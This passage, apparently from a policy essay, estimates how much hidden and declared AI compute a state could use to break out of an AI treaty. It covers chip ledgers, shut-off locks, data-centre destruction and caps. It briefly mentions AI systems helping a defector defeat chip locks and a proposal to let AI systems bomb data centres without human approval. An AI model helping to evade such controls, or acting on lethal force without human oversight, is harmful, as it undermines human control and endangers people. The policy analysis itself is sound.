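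A sudden improvement in algorithms would be worse for the estimate than a steady leak. In a discussion of the scenario started by the AI Futures Project, one participant imagined that both governments know of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could use it on hidden hardware, and the deal would hold only if both were frightened enough of the technology to refrain. A covert capacity of 1.5%, or much less, would then be more than enough to build superintelligence.

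The same hidden stock is also more useful under some treaties than others. A member of the Plan A team argued that 100,000 secret chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have strong AI and the permitted level would keep rising. Under an indefinite halt, he said, a hidden project could spend ten years making its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and end up ahead of the whole world. He was unsure which treaty was better overall. If he is right about hidden projects, secret computing capacity would matter more as the years pass under a halt like MIRI's, even if no new chips go missing.

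### Whether spies would find it

Many people who doubt that covert projects are a serious danger rely on espionage to expose them. The Plan A team thinks someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. It is more confident that better tools, including reliable lie detectors, would settle the matter by 2040. A critic of the plan, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. He expected other powers to bomb the project, and thought the United States and China would foresee this and not attempt one.

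The best argument that a large secret project would be exposed is its size. At the power use of an H100, half a million chips would need about 500 MW, though newer chips would need less. They would fill either one of the world's larger data centres or about 50 sites of 10,000 chips each, and every site needs builders, technicians and suppliers. If each of 50 sites independently had a 5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed that year would be about 92%. The critic also pointed out that most chips would probably wear out after about five years, so a project that needed more than a decade would have to keep buying replacements, and each purchase could expose it.

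These arguments are much weaker for a stock the size of State X's. Its seven sites would have only a 30% chance of exposure in a year on the same assumption, and its chips would not wear out in 400 days. The calculation also overstates how much each extra site adds to the risk, because one organisation would run security at all of them, and methods that worked at one would probably work at the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer records. The very wide range in Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China also suggests that hidden chips are hard to count, though intelligence agencies may know more than they publish.

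Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about whether the threat of exposure would deter a government. Some replied to the critic that each of the two powers could gain an advantage by building a stronger AI than the treaty allowed, however dangerous both believed AI to be. A more frightened government would negotiate a lower limit and then have the same incentive to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating. Both claims are plausible, but neither gives the authority a number to use in its estimate.

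The authority would therefore do better not to lower State X's 72,300 just because spies might one day find the chips. The ledger records how much compute a secret project could have, not how long the project could last before spies found it. Past searches that found nothing are a better reason to lower the figure, to the extent that they would have found the chips if they were there.

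## Estimating how fast a state could break out openly

An open breakout is easier to estimate than a secret project, because inspectors have already counted most of the chips the state would use. The breakout ledger adds three entries:

breakout stock = declared chips usable after withdrawal + hidden chips + chips that factories could add before others respond

In this illustration, State X has 940,000 declared H100-equivalents and 62,900 hidden ones, the upper bound from the covert ledger, for a total of 1,002,900. The total would be lower if the state could not use some of the declared chips in time because they were abroad, in storage or under a foreign lock. In the simplest case, every chip runs from the first day and factories supply no new ones.

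### The basic formula

breakout time = danger level in FLOP ÷ (usable chips × FLOP per chip per day)

At 40% utilisation, each chip does about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day and State X's whole stock does about 3.4 × 10^25. State X would then need about 29 days to reach an illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP. It would need 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 at 50%. The hidden chips make little difference, since the declared chips alone would take 31 days at 40% utilisation.

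Twenty-nine days would give governments very little time to respond. Heinonen allowed three to four weeks just for the IAEA to notice an open Iranian breakout and for its board to act. Other states would know at once if State X expelled its inspectors, but they would still have to agree on a response and carry it out.

In the covert ledger, the authority added 9,400 H100-equivalents for the 1% of computing time on declared chips that inspectors could miss. It should not add them here, because the breakout estimate already counts those chips among the 940,000 and assumes State X would use them all day.

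The authority should account for secret work done before the breakout by subtracting it from the danger level instead of adding it to the chip count. If State X had used its full covert capacity of 72,300 H100-equivalents on the same training run for 100 days beforehand, it would have done about a quarter of the 10^27 FLOP. After breaking out, it could finish the rest in 22 days.

### Losing chips part-way

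Suppose other states disable 80% of State X's declared chips on day 10. By then State X has done about a third of the work. It still has 188,000 declared chips and 62,900 hidden ones, a quarter of its original stock. The rest of the run would have taken another 19 days at full strength. It now takes four times as long, about 77 days, so the breakout time is about 87 days. The general rule is:

breakout time = days before the loss + days still needed at full strength × (chips before ÷ chips after)

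The table applies it to State X for other dates and other shares of the declared chips. All the figures are illustrative.

| Day of the loss | 50% of declared chips disabled | 80% disabled | 100% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 54 days | 113 days | 450 days |
| Day 10 | 46 days | 87 days | 315 days |
| Day 20 | 37 days | 57 days | 166 days |

Responding quickly matters more the more declared chips the response disables. Acting on day 1 instead of day 20 gains 17 days if half the declared chips stop working, but more than nine months if they all do. The hidden chips also become much more important, because they are only 6% of State X's original stock but a quarter of what remains if 80% of the declared chips stop working, and all of what remains if every declared chip does. Inspectors who searched for hidden chips would therefore also make a later response to a breakout more effective.

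This arithmetic assumes that progress slows in proportion to the chips lost, which is reasonable for one training run but less so for a state that uses AI systems to do AI research. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion only about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, State X would slow down by a factor of about 2.6 when it lost three-quarters of its chips and would finish in about 60 days instead of 87. The authority could easily overestimate how much time a partial shutdown would gain.

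### What could slow a breakout

Chips in storage take time to install. If State X kept half its declared chips in storage and needed 20 days to get them running, its breakout time would rise from 29 days to about 39. If installation took more than 55 days, the other chips would finish the run before the stored ones were ready. A state with an empty data centre ready could install the chips much faster, so inspectors should look for spare halls as well as check the seals on the crates.

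Storage can also protect chips from a response. Under Plan A, countries keep some of their compute in "cold storage", roughly matching what they had before the deal, and the plan's arrangements for destroying data centres do not threaten it. Forethought mentions this mainly for its effect on the balance between the United States and China. In a breakout, it means that stored chips may start late but still be working after the declared data centres are gone.

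Slow links between sites could matter more. If State X's largest site held 200,000 H100-equivalents and had to do the run alone, the run would take about 146 days. The other sites could probably shorten it by testing variations of the training method or producing practice answers for the model to learn from, since neither job requires constant communication. A state that had left the treaty could also move chips into one place without having to hide the move from satellites. The authority might reasonably allow some extra time for poor links, but 146 days would be too long.

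Chips hosted abroad may not count toward the stock at all if the host or a rival can cut them off. If 300,000 of State X's declared chips were hosted in such places and were cut off on the first day, its breakout time would be about 42 days. If the host was an ally that might keep them running, the authority should assume 29 days.

### What could speed one up

A state that had saved a strong model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could build on that model instead of starting over. If a saved model spared State X half of the illustrative 10^27 FLOP, the state could do the rest in about 15 days. Weights are much easier to hide than chips because they fit on ordinary storage drives. Inspectors could watch a company delete a model and still not know whether a copy existed.

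Preparation is harder to express in FLOP. In the basic formula, the training run starts on the day of the breakout, which is realistic only if the state already has engineers, data and tested code. Permitted work could supply much of this. A team that keeps a large data centre running for ordinary users learns how to deal with failed chips and overloaded networks, and a supervised small training run can serve as a rehearsal for a large one. Finke points out that when a treaty expires on a fixed date, developers who are confident that states won't renew it can spend the last months getting ready.

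Under Plan A, the algorithms companies publish would include some that the participating governments had banned as too dangerous. Forethought argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using all the banned algorithms.

Growth in compute has the same effect on a larger scale. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a country that is one year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029 and might be only a month away by 2033. Forethought calculates that Plan A would multiply the world's compute by about 100 by 2033 and by another 100 by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a single day in 2040.

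If these figures are roughly right, a breakout estimate made when a treaty begins would soon be useless. But the figures come from a plan that deliberately lets compute grow. Under a treaty that held State X to its current stock of chips, saved models and better methods would still shorten the 29 days, but new chips would not.

### Sanctions

Most proposals begin with sanctions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes escalating measures, from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware. The team applies them to any state that is credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not that state ever joined the agreement. A member that wants to leave must first spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. If it then races for superintelligence, it faces the same measures.

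The authority cannot subtract any chips from its breakout estimate just because those withdrawal rules exist, since a state that intended to race would have no reason to follow them. If a state did follow them, it would have almost no breakout capacity left on the day it became free to use that capacity.

The team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology. North Korea faced crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's programme. But North Korea built its weapons anyway, which makes it a discouraging example for a breakout measured in weeks. Sanctions work by making a state poorer over months and years, and State X would need to hold out for only 29 days.

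Sanctions could still deter a state from starting a breakout. Finke assumes that nothing physically prevents the great powers from violating an agreement, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the countries it betrayed. Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from that trade. A government that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient or dominant would have little reason to fear an embargo.

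### Shared shut-off keys

Finke also mentions a more favourable kind of agreement, in which the parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke hopes states will set this up but assumes throughout the paper that they haven't.

Kokotajlo describes a possible design in which new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If one state broke out, the other could shut down those chips by withholding the codes, without firing a missile or entering a building. The state breaking out would have to defeat the lock to keep using them.

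The time between codes would have to be much shorter than the breakout time. If each code lasted a month, State X could collect one, expel the inspectors and finish its run before the code expired. If codes were issued daily and 80% of its declared chips had locks, State X would lose the use of those chips on day 1 and need about 113 days to finish the run.

That estimate depends on the locks surviving an attack by the government that physically holds them. Forethought warns that a defector could secretly disable the shut-off mechanism in advance, and that millions of expert-level AI systems could help look for weaknesses. It suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against helping with this, but admits that the people who strengthen the locks also need to study how to break them. Kokotajlo accepts that politicians may distrust a mechanism they can't see working.

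Locks would also not cover hidden chips, and probably not most chips made before the treaty. The authority should therefore count locked chips as disabled only if inspectors have tested the locks on a random sample, preferably by withholding codes and checking that the chips stop. Even then, it would be wise to keep a second estimate that assumes every lock fails.

A working lock creates a different danger, because the state that holds the keys could use them in an ordinary dispute. Kokotajlo does not want countries "deleting each other's compute left and right" over a trade dispute. Plan A relies on the expectation of retaliation to deter such shutdowns.

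### Destroying data centres

The AI Futures Project writes that under Plan A humanity "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. This is meant to return both sides to roughly the compute they had before the deal, so that the resumed race is no faster than the one they gave up.

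Plan A puts the new data centres in Mongolia and Canada so that they could be attacked without starting a world war. Kokotajlo thinks that missiles aimed at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start one. He would use both foreign sites and shut-off codes, partly because some people he consulted thought foreign sites were politically impossible and others thought the codes were. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for other host countries, which might want a share of the data centres or a say in how AI develops.

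The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists the means they had in mind, including espionage, cyberattacks, insiders who tamper with models, and physical strikes on data centres or their power supply. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls compute destruction "a version of MAIM".

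MAIM and Plan A differ mainly in what they require beforehand. MAIM needs no treaty, because states could develop the means of sabotage by themselves. Under Plan A, the rivals agree in advance to make their new data centres easy to destroy. This should make the outcome of an attack more predictable, which a breakout estimate needs. Under MAIM, the authority would have to guess how many chips a cyberattack might stop and for how long.

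Forethought says other states might not detect the violation in time, might not be able to destroy the chips quickly, or might choose not to. Detection would be hardest if the state appeared to comply while misusing declared data centres. Plan A calls for publishing research logs as the work happens, to shorten the delay before a violation is detected. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a company a month between visits to do as it liked.

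A delay in destroying the chips could let the defector fly in troops to defend its data centres, or copy out its weights and methods before the chips are destroyed. Forethought suggests banning a country's forces from the area around its data centres abroad. More participants would make the problem harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop a European breakout alone, and would have to trust China to do its part.

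Forethought is most worried that a state would not choose to destroy its rival's data centres, because it would lose its own too. Nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of such losses to stop a state from striking, whereas compute destruction requires a state to accept them. If the United States broke the deal, China could wreck both economies or join the race with its data centres intact. Destruction might even leave China relatively weaker. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but their shares of the compute in cold storage are 80% and 8%. If only the compute in cold storage survived, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

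Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be huge, so that states accept it only to prevent something they fear more. He accepts that a state might still defect, expecting the others not to carry out their threat. For example, under a new, strongly pro-AI president, American companies might say that they had found a safe route to superintelligence, and other governments might be worried but not enough to ruin their economies. He argues that this would still be better than the present race, because the danger would at least look moderate to people who had studied it for several years.

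This is a fair defence of Plan A as a whole, but it does little to help an authority estimate breakout time. Uncertain governments will want to deliberate, and in Forethought's version of 2033 they would have about two weeks. The plan also does not settle how they would decide. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that it contains no actual decision procedures. Kokotajlo himself expects complicated negotiations over who gets the power to destroy what, and thinks they could plausibly fail.

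Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. The proposal would also conflict with the pledge, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

Outside the debate over Plan A, American analysts have begun to consider intervention without a treaty. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at human level across a wide range of tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to consider attacking Chinese data centres. The report recommends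 only an exercise, but if that exercise found no workable option, the result would be useful to a treaty authority too.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the think tank RAND, would instead make the AI industry more resilient, in the hope of deterring conflict over AI and keeping American progress going through any disruption. A state that had done this thoroughly could also withstand the response to its own breakout. If State X's preparations let it lose only half of its declared chips to an attack on day 10, instead of 80%, its breakout time would be 46 days instead of 87.

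The authority should publish 29 days as its main estimate and 87 days as a conditional one, because the longer estimate depends heavily on whether other governments would dare to disable the chips. It could rely on the longer estimate only if the states concerned had the means to disable the chips, had practised using those means, and had agreed who would give the order.

### Chip factories after withdrawal

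New chips would matter little in a fast breakout but a lot in one that other states had disrupted. Suppose State X's factories could deliver 1,000 ready-to-run H100-equivalents a day, and other states left both the factories and the new chips alone. This figure is also illustrative, and it is generous.

| State X's situation | Without new chips | With 1,000 new chips a day |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 29 days | just under 29 days |
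| 80% of declared chips disabled on day 10 | 87 days | 75 days |
| All declared chips disabled on day 10 | 315 days | 146 days |

In the last case, new chips do more than half of the work remaining after day 10, and a response that spared the factories would lose more than half of the time it had gained. State X would also need somewhere to run the new chips. If other states had shut down its old chips remotely, it could put the new ones in the same buildings. If they had destroyed the buildings, it might have to wait four months, the record construction time Finke cites, or 12 months, the fastest planned schedule for a site drawing a gigawatt.

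Forethought therefore argues that compute destruction has to include chip factories, and eventually the robots that could rebuild them. By the late 2030s of the Plan A scenario, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that any government would do this, and notes that Nvidia alone lobbied Washington into removing export controls on its chips. A smaller economy of chips and robots would be easier to give up, which is an argument for limiting both early.

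MIRI's draft treaty is meant to limit the problem before any state withdraws. It includes a presumption that members may buy AI chips from one another, but no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a state that bought a large stock and then withdrew would gradually lose its advantage, whereas one that bought the equipment could keep producing chips for many years. The worst case would be a state that joined the treaty, built a chip industry with other members' help, and then withdrew.

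The restriction would work best against states that have no advanced chip industry yet. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies were all members, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. The restriction would be much less effective if China withdrew, because China is already trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain at home, though the team considers its progress slow. For such a state, the breakout estimate would have to include the expected output of its chip factories, and other states would have to decide in advance whether their response would extend to those factories.

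## Where to set the two thresholds

Each ledger needs a cap, and the authority derives both caps from the danger level, which is an amount of computation measured in FLOP. To convert that amount into a number of chips, the authority must estimate how long a state could use the chips before anyone stopped it.

### From the danger level to two caps

For secret work, what matters is how long a hidden project might run before other states found it:

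covert cap = danger level ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × days unseen)

Suppose the danger level is 10^27 FLOP and a project might stay hidden for three years. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, so the cap is about 26,700 H100-equivalents. State X's illustrative covert capacity of 72,300 is well over the cap. The table gives the cap for other assumptions.

| Danger level | Unseen for 1 year | Unseen for 3 years | Unseen for 10 years |
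|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 270 | 80 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 2,700 | 800 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,100 | 26,700 | 8,000 |

If other states could reliably find a hidden project within a year, State X would comply without giving up any chips. Most of the other caps are too small to verify by searching, which becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site. Supply records could not verify a cap of 800 either, because the standard error of the estimate of State X's supply is 20,000.

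State X could get below 26,700 by combining three remedies. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Hidden chips (upper bound) | Misuse of declared chips | Covert capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 62,900 | 9,400 | 72,300 |
| Factory records cut the standard error to 5,000 | 38,200 | 9,400 | 47,600 |
| State X surrenders 15,000 undeclared chips for destruction | 23,200 | 9,400 | 32,600 |
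| Closer monitoring cuts the missed share from 1% to 0.3% | 23,200 | 2,800 | 26,000 |

Better records alone would not be enough, because 30,000 chips would still be missing even if the records had no errors. Destroying declared chips would hardly help, since scrapping 100,000 of them would lower the estimate of covert capacity by only 1,000 chips. A state that had hidden nothing would have no undeclared chips to surrender, so it would have to prove what had happened to the missing ones.

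The breakout cap uses the response time instead, plus a margin for error:

breakout cap = danger level ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × (response time + margin))

If other states needed 60 days to stop an open breakout and the authority added a 30-day margin, the minimum breakout time would be 90 days and the cap would be about 325,000 H100-equivalents. State X has about a million, which gives it a breakout time of 29 days, so it would have to give up two-thirds of its chips or accept remote locks. If other states could count on using the locks to shut down 80% of its declared chips on the first day, its breakout time would be about 113 days, and it could keep all its chips.

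The breakout cap depends heavily on the margin. The September 2026 essay on breakout time proposed two to three years, which would put the cap between 26,700 and 40,000 chips. A state could then openly hold barely more chips in total than it could hide under the three-year covert cap.

Neither formula accounts for a state that starts the work in secret and finishes it in the open. To guard against that, the authority would have to divide the danger level between the ledgers. If it allotted half to each, both caps would halve, to about 13,300 and 162,000. State X would then be over the covert cap again, even after all three remedies.

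### The limits in published proposals

Nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous, and the published proposals don't try to give a figure. They set limits on training runs, and those limits can be well below the level their authors expect to be dangerous.

Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They expect models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time and want some room for algorithms to improve. They cite precedents for setting a limit below what states already have. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads.

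Monitoring would begin at the proposed lower limit of 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless. Monitoring runs between the two limits would also let inspectors see how much algorithms were improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research.

A third limit, 10^23 FLOP, covers post-training, meaning any further training of a finished model. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them free to download. A treaty can still stop large modifications to these models, though it can't stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

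Four of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* lists give numerical limits. Earlier sections discussed two of them. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Banned run (FLOP) | Run needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Banned computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None |
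| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |

The thresholds in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, so caps calculated from them would differ by the same factor. If the danger level is 10^24 FLOP and secret computing could go undetected for three years, a whole country could have only 27 unaccounted-for H100s, a limit no inspector could verify. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by limiting the size of each unmonitored cluster instead of the national total. An authority that wanted to cap the total would have to set and defend a separate, higher danger level.

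Negotiators could base the danger level on experience. The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2025 without causing a catastrophe. One critic of MIRI's draft pointed out that 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to do that much computation, and suggested allowing unmonitored clusters of 64. But past runs show only that models trained with the methods of their day were tolerable. A danger level of 10^27 FLOP is only twice the size of those runs, so it is neither especially cautious nor especially reckless.

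### Whether compute limits what a state can build

A cap on chips works only if a state needs many of them to build something dangerous. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects this to stop being true. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses an older scenario in which a small team builds superintelligence in days, weeks or months with very little compute. He expects a new kind of learning algorithm to replace today's language models, and thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch.

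MIRI's draft restricts research partly for this reason. Scher and colleagues worry about steady improvement, an entirely different approach to AI, and sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step.

Someone replied, in the discussion of Zvi's post on Plan A, that sudden leaps that need far less than frontier compute have been rare, and that nobody had explained why Plan A would make them more common. Governments also can't yet get around a cap by using ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could use in secret.

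The usual measure of steady progress is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. The best-known estimate, published in 2024, is a factor of three. More recent ones are mostly higher:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a factor of four or five, depending on which family of Meta's LLaMA models it uses to fit the calculation, with intervals from one or two up to ten.
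- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023–2025. It forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho adds that his answer might depend on what he had for breakfast.

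A danger level of 10^27 FLOP would fall to 10^26 in about two years if it dropped by a factor of three each year, or in one year if it dropped by a factor of ten, so any cap would need regular revision.

The highest of these rates probably overstates the problem for a treaty. MIRI measured how little compute developers needed to match a capability that someone else had already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Under a pause, nobody should have a model at the danger level to copy. A secret project could use distillation to catch up with the best permitted model, but it would then have to reach the danger level without a stronger model to learn from.

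Other evidence suggests that much of the measured progress depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. The features they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other known improvements added a further gain of less than tenfold.

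They then trained Transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

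If this is right, better algorithms help a small hidden project much less than the headline rates imply. Some of the measured progress also came from using the same few ideas at greater scale, and that part would stop once developers could no longer build larger clusters.

But the largest experiment used only about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale. Epoch AI thinks that both scale and better training data matter, and points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. A small project could also use better data if it could get it.

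Byrnes largely agrees that progress in language models has been slow. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that core algorithms, apart from the Transformer, had become perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 from 2019 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He attributes about 6-fold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better algorithms and 2.5-fold to tuning for particular machines.

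His fear of a basement superintelligence therefore doesn't rest on the trend in language models, so evidence about that trend can't refute it. A chip cap seems able to constrain systems like today's for some years, but it would be almost worthless against a new kind of algorithm that needed very little compute. The authority has no good way to estimate how likely such an algorithm is. AI systems that do research might also make existing methods much more efficient. Ho gives about a 15% chance that automated research would make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Such a gain would lower a danger level of 10^27 FLOP to 10^22, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week.

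### Experiments and reinforcement learning

So far the danger level has been based on one large training run, but developers also spend compute on experiments. Suppose a project had to do 3 × 10^27 FLOP of experiments before a final run of 10^27. It would need four times as much compute, and the three-year covert cap could rise to about 107,000. The authority should be reluctant to raise the cap, because a secret project could skip many experiments by reading other people's results. It could also spread the rest over several small sites, which it could not easily do with the final run.

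Limits on compute would do little by themselves to stop research into better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two leading open models and estimates the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s, or with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2. The experiments for the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in little more than a day.

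Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his figures omit failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Those tests can be essential, because many improvements that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI. The compute used to develop new improvements was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research after all. Under a treaty, though, researchers would have good reason to look for improvements that needed less compute.

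Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, also makes the caps harder to set. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. On some science and mathematics tests, training the first models to reason at length was equivalent to about a tenfold gain in efficiency. A state that already has a strong permitted model might therefore need far less than 10^27 FLOP to make it dangerous. If it needed 10^26 FLOP, the three-year covert cap would fall to about 2,700.

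This kind of training may need more compute in future. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing it at the same rate for at most a year or two before running short of compute. But it is harder to police than an ordinary training run. Much of it consists of a model producing answers, which resembles serving customers, so inspectors could more easily miss it on declared chips. If they missed training that used more than 2.8% of the computing time on State X's declared chips, State X would exceed the 26,700 cap without hiding any chips.

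The authority should keep two danger levels, one for a project that starts from nothing and one for a project that starts from the best model the state is known to have. The second applies to any state with a serious AI industry.

### Equal, proportional and alliance caps

A danger level is an absolute amount of compute, so the formulas give every state the same cap unless response times differ. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. A breakout cap of 325,000 would require the United States to give up about 98% of its chips and China about 84%, and would erase the American lead.

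Proportional cuts would preserve the US lead but would not make the two countries equally safe from each other. If each gave up 90% of its chips, the United States would keep 1.5 million and could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days, while China would keep 200,000 and need 146 days. China would have little reason to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

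START set equal limits of 6,000 deployed warheads, but the two superpowers already had similar arsenals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A country that thinks its lead in AI could become permanent has less reason to accept either.

Equal caps would affect the United States and China differently. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the possibility that China could gain from destroying everyone's compute, because its economy depends less on AI chips than the American economy does. China could gain from deep cuts by agreement for the same reason. The United States might reasonably ask for something in return, such as trade concessions or more time to comply.

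States could also get around national caps by pooling their chips. Ten allies with 325,000 chips each could reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine days if they could combine them effectively. This favours the side with more allies that own data centres. A cap on the whole alliance would remove that advantage, but its members would have to divide the allowance, and a state that doubted its allies would resent having their chips counted as its own.

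Taiwan would be an especially awkward case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is in dispute. It already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar one for AI. That would let inspectors count the chips, but negotiators would still have to decide which state's cap the chips fell under.

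Requiring the same minimum breakout time of each state seems more promising than allowing each the same number of chips. The United States could keep a larger stock if it put more of its chips under locks that China could trust, or in places where China could disable them. It would keep most of the economic value of its lead but could not use that lead in a sudden race. Either way, the covert cap should be the same for every state, since 50,000 hidden chips are as dangerous in a large country as in a small one.

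### Dismantling the chip supply

Some people who want a long pause would go much further and destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories and equipment used to make them, to greatly lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that without existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Their draft leaves the chips in place because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that strong inspections, with the will to enforce them, would be enough.

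Dismantling large declared data centres would also simplify the accounting. States would have no computing time at those sites to misuse, and any sizeable group of working chips would be evidence of a violation. Smugglers would have no legal chip trade in which to hide their shipments.

The main objection is about chips that inspectors fail to find. According to the Plan A team member's argument mentioned earlier, 100,000 of them could matter far more after a long halt than under Plan A. 100,000 H100-equivalents were about 0.5% of all those sold by the end of 2025. If the world kept only 500,000 others, 100,000 undiscovered ones would be a sixth of the total, and possibly more than any single government had.

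The hidden chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP with or without dismantling. Whether dismantling makes them more dangerous therefore depends on which outcome one fears. Their relative share matters much more if the fear is that one state would dominate the rest than if it is that a superintelligence would escape human control. In the second case, other countries' chips offer protection only if those countries' AI could help to detect or contain the superintelligence.

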